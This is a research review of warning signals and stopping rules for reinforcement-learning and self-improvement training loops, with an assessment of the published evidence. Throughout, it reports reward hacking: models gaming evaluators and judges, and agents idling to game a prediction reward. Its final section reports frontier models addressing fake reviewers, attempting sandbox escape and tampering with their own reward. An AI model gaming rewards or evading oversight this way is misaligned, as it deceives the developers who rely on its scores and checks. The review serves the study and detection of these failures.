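False alarms are hard to avoid because developers check a signal many times. If a healthy run has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm in any one round, it has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 15 rounds. Requiring alarms in two consecutive rounds cuts that to 12%. Both figures assume the rounds are independent.

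Early warning matters less if the developer saves a copy of the model from every round. If a measurement then reveals a decline two rounds late, the developer has wasted two rounds of computing but still has the best model. A late warning does more harm when there are few saved copies, rounds are expensive, or no one has a trusted test for choosing among the copies.

### How the usual signals compare

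| Signal | Needs trusted answers or ratings? | When it changes | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out gold accuracy | Yes | During the fall | Sampling noise |
| Gap between proxy and gold reward | Yes | Often before the fall | A proxy that simply improves faster |
| KL divergence | No | Throughout training, sometimes with a jump during the fall | Useful learning |
| Entropy | No | Sometimes before the fall | Growing confidence in right answers |
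| Spread of rewards within a group | No | Sometimes before the fall | Problems the model has mastered |
| Response length | No | Before or during the fall, for some exploits | Reasoning that really needs more or fewer words |
| Pass@k | Yes | Sometimes before pass@1 falls | Sharpening that improves single answers |
| Label accuracy | Yes | Sometimes before the fall | Harder problems |

Held-out accuracy measures what matters, but it is noisy on small tests. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 16 points with 36 problems, 4.4 points with 500 and 3.1 points with 1,000. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, describes using about 36 questions to choose among saved versions of a search agent. The highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance, and the peak scores were 7 to 11 points lower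 on 500 questions.

Comparing the proxy reward with the gold reward shows why the two have separated. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator that answered questions about each solution. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Stopping when validation accuracy peaked avoided the collapse, as did giving the evaluator known answers for 1% of the prompts. A small trusted set can therefore be useful in training as well as in testing. Testing requires a separate set, however, because a model may improve only on the problems it trains on.

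Early measurements of the gold reward might also predict its peak. Under the overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the gold reward per unit of distance is

$$\frac{R(d)}{d}=\alpha-\beta\log d,$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and the peak comes when this ratio has fallen to $\beta$. Suppose the ratio is 3.00 at $d=1$ and 2.31 at $d=2$. Then $\beta=1$ and the predicted peak is at $d\approx7.4$, or 55 nats of KL. But a quadratic curve, which fitted DPO about as well, passes through the same two points and peaks at $d\approx2.7$, or 7 nats. A forecast made this early depends almost entirely on the assumed formula. Average rewards can also hide a mismatch that a comparison of whole distributions, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, would reveal.

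KL divergence can be measured without labels, but no single limit works for every loop. In He et al.'s experiments with majority-vote training, a run on 32 problems stayed stable, with a KL of 0.057 after 600 steps, while a run on 512 problems collapsed with a KL about twice as high. Verma's suggested limit of about 0.5 would have missed that collapse. In Wolf et al.'s RLHF experiments, policies could still do well at 50 nats or more. Units may explain much of the difference, because some researchers average KL over tokens and others add it up over the response. A KL of 0.1 per token comes to 100 nats over a 1,000-token response.

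The spread of rewards within a group shows whether GRPO has a learning signal. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a 50% success rate and about 0.1 at both 1% and 99%. A shrinking spread therefore means that learning is about to stop, either because the model nearly always succeeds or because it nearly always fails. Distinguishing the two cases requires a trusted success rate, since the average majority-vote reward can't do so.

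A change in response length can reveal an exploit, but the direction depends on the reward. In He and colleagues' comparison of rewards, one made answers too short and two others filled them with repetition. In the pattern Verma describes, the typical answer keeps getting longer from about step 100 to step 200 while correctness stays level.

Length and formatting can also explain a fall in accuracy. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training on legal reasoning cut accuracy from 50.0% to 7.2%. The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop. Average length rose from 107 to 193 words, and most responses seem to have stopped at the length limit. Of the roughly 35 answers still in the required format, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. That sample is small, and a smaller test suggested the opposite,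 so it is unclear whether the model kept its legal ability. Tracking format errors separately would at least have shown the developer that most responses lacked a properly formatted answer.

Label accuracy, the share of the loop's own labels that are correct, can fall early. In R-Zero it was already falling while the 4-billion-parameter solver was still improving. But low label accuracy doesn't always mean failure, since He and colleagues' model improved even when almost all the labels were wrong. Reward accuracy, the share of responses that received the correct reward, can also give a false alarm. When He and colleagues had a model verify its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, reward accuracy dropped around step 200 and then recovered. True performance kept rising throughout, so stopping at the first drop would have missed much of the improvement.

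### Measuring whether a round contains anything new

Wang and colleagues developed a signal for self-play called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. This model, with 160 million parameters, never solves any problems. It only learns what the round's text looks like. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text compared with the text it trained on:

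$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average prediction error per token, measured as negative log-probability. $C_t$ is near zero if the new round's data resembles the old round's.

When the small model fits the old data exactly, its error on the new data equals the entropy of the new data plus the KL divergence between the two rounds. Subtracting its error on the old data gives

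$$C_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the round's data and $H$ is entropy. The two effects can cancel. Suppose half of one round's questions are algebra and half are geometry, and the next round is 80% algebra. The KL divergence is 0.28 bits, but entropy has fallen by 0.28 bits, so $C_t$ is zero even though the data has changed. This suits the purpose, because the second round contains nothing that the first didn't.

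In Wang and colleagues' 15-round run, $C_t$ reached zero at round 3 and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4. The variance of rewards, the policy's entropy and two measures of how varied the text was fluctuated without giving a clear warning. The decline began less than six rounds after $C_t$ reached zero. Wang and colleagues date it from round 9, but accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% by round 8.

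The paper describes this run inconsistently. It first calls the run R-Zero, but later calls it a plain loop that checks answers against known ones and lists R-Zero separately, with a peak at round 9. If the later description is right, accuracy fell even though the labels were correct.

Their stopping rule ends training when $C_t$ stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They applied it to this run and five other methods, all on the same 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the accuracy of the models it selected with three alternatives.

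| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Average round chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Always use round 15 | 39.0% | 15.0 |
| Learnable information gain | 46.3% | 6.3 |
| Held-out accuracy fails to improve for two rounds | 47.0% | 7.7 |
| Best model in hindsight | 47.2% | 7.7 |

The rule recovered 90% of the accuracy lost by training to round 15, without labels. Using held-out accuracy instead recovered 98%, so it is the better signal when labels are available. The small model adds only 1–4% overhead to training. The timing was similar on a Llama model and in a programming task.

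All six runs eventually declined, so they can't show how often the rule would stop a loop that was going to keep improving. The comparison also doesn't include stopping at a fixed round. Accuracy peaked between rounds 4 and 9 in every run, so always stopping at round 7 might have worked nearly as well. When one loop switched from mathematics to programming, the alarm came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

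A more basic limit is that the signal measures how unfamiliar the text is, and unfamiliar text can be wrong or useless. A question-setter that kept inventing new kinds of ambiguous question would keep $C_t$ high while the solver learned nothing.

### A rule for one kind of collapse

Other warnings are designed to detect a particular exploit. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. The task reward was 10 points for finishing within 50 steps and zero otherwise. Because success was rare at first, an agent also earned a small reward whenever its prediction of what it would see next became more accurate.

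That reward looked too small to matter, but GRPO magnified it. When every attempt in a group fails, attempt $i$ earns $\lambda s_i$, where $s_i$ is its total improvement in prediction and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Ignoring a penalty for invalid actions, its advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The constant cancels, so making the reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect. Runs with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all collapsed.

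The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable by doing almost nothing. A collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, so it would have scored better on a check of rule-following. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the agent succeeded 51.6% of the time, about the same as an agent trained without the prediction reward.

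Wang's warning rule has three conditions:

- The policy's entropy has declined.
- Its predictions are at least 95% accurate.
- Its games last at least 95% of the maximum length.

Wang set the rule's thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied it unchanged to 14 others. It detected all three collapses in that set, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. Among the 11 runs that didn't collapse, it raised one alarm, on an agent that did somewhat worse than the baseline in a later, larger test. Wang had used two of the 11 to design the rule, so only nine were independent tests.

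With so few runs, the true detection rate could be as low as 29% and the false-alarm rate as high as 41% (the ends of the 95% intervals). Wang never scored the rule on several runs that finished later, including five that collapsed. The rule also doesn't cover a different collapse in an 8-billion-parameter model, where the games didn't run to the maximum length and responses shrank from 179 to 36 tokens.

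The 13-step warning may have come too late. Wang measured lead time to the point where success fell to nearly zero and stayed there, but performance had usually started to fall 10 to 40 steps before success first reached zero. After that decline, nothing Wang tried restored an agent's performance. Success stayed at zero when Wang trained for 120 more steps, gradually removed the prediction reward, or switched to the version of GRPO that would have prevented the collapse. Removing the reward while the agent was still improving did work. If a warning comes after the decline has begun, returning to an earlier copy of the agent is therefore a better response than adjusting the settings and continuing.

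### Thresholds from practice

Verma offers simpler rules from experience with reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, and says that such signals usually change 30 to 100 steps before the reward does:

| Signal | Suggested trigger |
|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps |
| KL from the reference policy | Above about 0.5 |
| Spread of rewards in a group | Falling toward zero |
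| Size of the weight updates | Sudden spikes |
| Format errors | A rising rate |

Verma presents the numbers as starting points, not universal limits, and advises setting them before training begins. Setting them early matters more than the exact values, because someone watching a run can easily find a reason to let it continue.

An agent's behaviour can change measurably before its reward does. In several failed runs of Verma's search agent, the number of searches per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma treats 1.5 times the normal number as a warning. Counting searches doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the same approach applies to other agents, since their tool calls or repeated actions are just as easy to count.

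### Why the findings on entropy disagree

Verma calls entropy the most predictive signal, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave no clear warning in self-play. Entropy is a consequence of sharpening, according to He and colleagues, and can't predict how well a model will train. In the dark-room experiments, relying on Verma's entropy floor of 0.10 alone would have caused three false alarms. One agent's entropy dipped to 0.095 while the agent was winning, another's reached 0.094 without a collapse, and a third's fell to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

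One reason for the disagreement is that these loops fail in different ways. In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped improving. Its reward came from real answers, so the main danger was that it would stop trying anything new, which entropy measures directly. In majority voting, the early gains come from sharpening, so entropy falls while accuracy is still rising, and low entropy accompanies both success and failure.

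After the dark-room agents collapsed, their entropy rose again, to between 0.39 and 0.52. A monitor that used only the current value would have classified them as healthy, so Wang's rule checks whether entropy has declined at any earlier point.

Researchers also measure different kinds of entropy. Policy entropy usually describes uncertainty about the next token, so it can stay high even if a model varies only its wording and always uses the same method. In the 15-round run, policy entropy showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues also measured the variety of solution methods across eight sampled solutions to each of 500 problems.

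| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 41.6% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Pass@8 | 73.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Entropy of solution methods | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.85 | 1.54 | 1.17 |
| Different correct methods per problem | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

Both measures of variety peaked in round 3, one round before accuracy. The first drop was only about 3%, too small to rely on in a single run, but by round 15 the variety of methods had fallen much further. Pass@8 peaked in the same round as pass@1, so it gave no early warning in this case.

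He et al. compared different models instead of following one model over time. Base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner, so high initial entropy didn't mean that a model was safe from collapse.

In the best version of Verma's search agent, entropy gradually fell from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy on one set of factual questions rose by 8.4 points. A fall in entropy is therefore a poor reason to stop training by itself, though it is a good reason to run a more expensive test.

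### Predicting failure before the main run

A short training run designed to fail can help a developer choose which model to train. He et al. train each candidate by majority vote until reward accuracy drops below 1%, and call that point the Model Collapse Step. The threshold marks an almost complete collapse. Suppose every answer to a problem is wrong and the most common one makes up 20% of the total. Majority vote wrongly rewards that 20% but correctly gives the other 80% nothing, so reward accuracy is 80%. Reward accuracy drops below 1% only when more than 99% of the responses give the same wrong answer.

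Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1. Testing all seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse took 662 steps and about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion tokens for training them all with known answers.

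Detecting when the model collapses requires correct answers, because they are needed to measure reward accuracy. He and colleagues say that the method needs no correct answers, but this is true only of the training. The seven models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the fast version, three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups.

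In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast exploitation itself. They found that a model's initial rate of exploitation doesn't determine when exploitation will take over, and that the timing varies even between repeats of the same run, so they predict a range of likely times. Their simulator learns from a few smaller training runs and estimates what would happen under untried training plans. By using it to choose the order of training tasks, they found plans that ran 96.6% longer before exploitation took over. The method works only for exploitation that a developer can detect, because the simulator has to learn from examples of it.

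### What to monitor in each kind of loop

A signal can stop revealing exploitation once it affects training. Deng and colleagues point out that intervening during training gives a model an incentive to hide its exploitation. Developers should therefore keep at least some measurements out of training. The following sets are small enough to run every round.

| Loop | Without trusted answers | With a small trusted set |
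|---|---|---|
| Retraining on raw outputs | Survival of rare items, and distance from the original data as well as from the last round | Prediction error on real data that the loop never uses |
| Iterated RLHF | KL from the original policy, response length | New human ratings of current responses, and separate tests for flattery and invented facts |
| Self-rewarding with a judge | Response length, and the average and spread of the grades | Human rankings of the answers that the judge preferred and rejected |
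| Majority vote | How often different problems get the same answer, format errors | Accuracy on held-out problems |
| Expert iteration | Share of problems with at least one passing answer, variety of methods | Pass@1 and pass@k on new problems, and a manual check of some passing answers |
| Self-play with a question-setter | Learnable information gain, share of the most common question types | Validity of a sample of questions, accuracy on outside problems |

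Saving frequent checkpoints is useful in all of these loops. In Lin's code training, most of the fall usually came in a single step, which left no time to respond to any signal.

A larger trusted set can reveal smaller declines. With 200 problems and one answer to each, chance alone can make two equally good models differ by about 10 points. A set this size can reveal the 14-point fall in the 15-round run, but not its first 5 points. Testing both models on the same problems and averaging several answers to each would reveal the decline sooner.

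## How strong is the evidence, and does it apply to frontier models?

Readers of a published study need repeated results on trusted tests, much as a developer watching a run does. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often studies report such results. Among papers posted up to October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract, they found 114 that reported an experiment running an improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursive self-improvement. Some systems retrain a model's weights, while others rewrite an agent's prompts, tools or code.

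| What the studies reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection, including the choice of checkpoint | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| At least two reruns of the whole loop, each tested separately from development | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control with random or missing feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |
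| Earlier and later improvement procedures compared from the same start on the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better procedure (15%) |

Some of these figures are probably too high. An AI assistant proposed most of the classifications, and people checked only some of them. A human coder independently classified a random sample, and a third reader settled the disagreements, siding with the human in 174 of 177 cases. Of the 22 self-described recursive systems in that sample, only 45% were tested on unused tasks, and 14% had two or more tested reruns. These percentages are rough because the sample is so small.

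The search also missed research that doesn't use the phrase, including much of the work on self-training, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same criteria to 20 well-known works, such as STaR and Meta-Rewarding. Nineteen had tests that were at least partly separate from development, but only five had tested reruns.

### A better model or a better loop?

To show that a loop accumulates gains, researchers have to test the model from each round on the same held-out problems. Suppose two loops each raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 50% over five rounds. One gains all 10 points in round 1, by teaching the model to format its answers, and then stalls, while the other gains 2 points every round. Only the second loop accumulates gains, but both final models have the same accuracy. Of the 45 studies that claim accumulating gains, 27 tested more than one round or checkpoint on the same held-out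 problems.

A steady rise in one run could still be luck, so reruns matter. They are expensive, and 66 of the 90 studies report a single run or don't give the number of runs.

Recursive self-improvement often also implies that later versions of a system are better at producing improvements. Comparing the gains from successive rounds can't establish this, because the model changes along with the procedure that improves it. Gains may shrink because the model is near its ceiling, even if the procedure has improved, or grow because the model has reached a point from which any procedure would do well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each version of a system is only ever improved by its own procedure, more runs of the same kind can't separate the effect of the model from that of the procedure.

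A swap test can show whether a later improvement procedure works better than an earlier one. Researchers apply each procedure to identical copies of one system, with the same budget, and test the results. In a test of this kind on a system called MetaRSI, the updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test on the research agent that had come to exploit its rewards less often. They used the agent and its human-designed predecessor to improve the same starting system, three times each. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and they reported the result as inconclusive.

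For a self-rewarding loop, a swap test could have the original model and the round-3 model each write and grade the same number of answers, then train a fresh copy of the original model on each dataset. If the copy trained on the round-3 model's data did better, the round-3 model would be the better teacher.

J-Zero compared a trained judge with a frozen one and found that updating the judge helped over a whole run. But the two runs soon had different policies as well as different judges, so the result doesn't show how the judges would compare on the same policy.

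### How picking the best score inflates it

Repeated selection on one benchmark can produce apparent progress without real improvement. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes to a model, none of which has any effect, and tests each version once on the same 500 problems. If every version has a 50% chance of solving each problem, the scores will have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A loop that keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far will accept about four of the 99. The best of the 100 scores, including the original model's, is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the final model will seem to have gained 5.6 points, although its expected gain on a fresh test is zero.

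Averaging 16 answers to each problem would cut the false gain to 1.4 points, but the loop could still select changes that help only on those 500 problems.

Real loops show both effects. In one study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, researchers retested 23 candidates that had been the best in their searches, and 19 of them averaged lower in the retests than in their first test. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 problems that guided its evolution, but gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of software problems that it hadn't used. Part of that difference may arise because the three sets aren't equally hard.

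The amount of inflation varies. Studies of ImageNet, a photograph-recognition benchmark, and of Kaggle competitions found less overfitting from repeated testing than worst-case theory predicts. The calculation above also does not account for the correlation between errors on a shared test set. The calculation is more useful as a warning about small tests than as a correction to subtract from published scores.

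Testing a model on new problems doesn't help if the judge grading its answers shares the training judge's bias. Suppose training increases the amount by which the training judge overrates the model's answers by 10 points. A second judge that shares half of that bias would overstate the model's improvement by 5 points. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee that it shares little of the bias. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to give wrong answers that its training judge accepted, and judges from other model families accepted many of them too.

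### When random rewards also raise the score

A second confound is that much of the evidence on self-rewarding and self-play comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards, some unrelated to correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
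|---|---|
| Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Putting some answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Majority voting seems to add 27 points when compared with the untrained model, but fewer than six when compared with random rewards. The random and wrong-answer rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, even Qwen gained at most 4.5 points from any reward other than known answers.

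Random rewards should cancel out on average, but Shao and colleagues suggest that the effect of GRPO's clipping rule does not. The rule limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, relative to its starting value. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Training can therefore strengthen habits that the model already has. For example, Qwen often writes Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training, over 90% contained code.

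Using code more often can't account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, using code 90% of the time would have raised overall accuracy to about 58%, and using it every time would have raised it to 61%. Training with random rewards raised it to nearly 71%.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama 3.1 8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. This test doesn't completely isolate memorisation, because random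 arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new.

Low starting scores also exaggerated the gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when a prompt uses the official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the models back to the level they could reach without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that, to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few examples in its prompt.

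Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that memorisation doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. They report such gains in Llama and QwQ models too, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They also prove limits on the size of the clipping effect, and conclude that clipping narrows the model's choices but provides no useful learning signal. However, their experiments mainly use MATH-500, and they cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

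A study of majority voting or self-play on Qwen needs a run with random rewards as a control, and ideally a second model family. Without them, we can't attribute all of the doubled accuracy that Shafayat and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to majority voting. Their evidence of a later collapse is less open to this objection, because the run with known answers kept improving on the same model and tests.

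### Small models and short runs

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many lasted only a few rounds. Experiments on larger models also tended to be brief. For example, the original 70-billion-parameter self-rewarding model graded its own outputs in only two rounds.

The studies that varied model size disagree about its effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models delayed overoptimisation, and larger R-Zero models seemed to decline later. But in Song and colleagues' self-checking loop, the generation-verification gap closed about as quickly at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion. In the process-based experiments, plain self-rewarding got worse in the third round for the 72-billion-parameter model but not for the smaller one. No simple extrapolation to a frontier model fits all four results.

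Small experiments could make self-training look either worse or better than it would be for frontier models. A stronger model may judge answers more accurately, but it may also exploit flaws that a small model can't find, such as a test that only looks random. Commercial training also differs in mixing human-written data with many kinds of task and reward.

Academic work can't settle this on its own. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, not systems that also change the standard they are judged by. They add that outsiders can see what leading AI companies do only through what those companies publish.

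### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest account of a flaw passing between frontier models. It traces a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and mentions increased again with GPT-5.4. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

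In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to score an answer with "goblin" or "gremlin" above an answer to the same task without them. During training, the model's use of these words grew by nearly the same proportion with the personality switched off as with it on. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made the words more common, the company reused some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and the next training stage strengthened the habit. It found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

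This shows that a frontier company reuses model outputs as training data and that an unintended habit can survive several releases, but not how much the reused data contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly. Training two copies of the model, one with the creature examples and one without, would separate the effect of the reused data from that of the reward, but OpenAI reports no such test. As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI identified the cause only after users had encountered the behaviour.

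Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reward exploitation more directly. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding more and more caveats to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these behaviors, and changed the training environments.

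By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking.

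Anthropic then ran a controlled test, training a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that monitoring or review had shown to be exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much. The experiment is strong evidence that exploitation can carry over to new tasks in a large model. But Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few bad environments do in an ordinary training mixture.

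OpenAI has also named its reinforcement learning environments as a source of misbehaviour. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both did so after their models broke into outside systems during tests, and that both paused some training for at least two weeks.

These accounts confirm that reward exploitation, carry-over and reused outputs occur in frontier models. They don't include the figures needed to tell whether exploitation compounds, such as how often successive models exploit rewards on the same tests, or how much of each model's training data came from its predecessors. The companies also chose what to publish, mostly after something had gone wrong, so little is known publicly about their loops that ran without trouble. In a separate report covered by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than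 80% of its merged code*, Anthropic warns that misalignment could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. Testing this forecast would require the missing figures.
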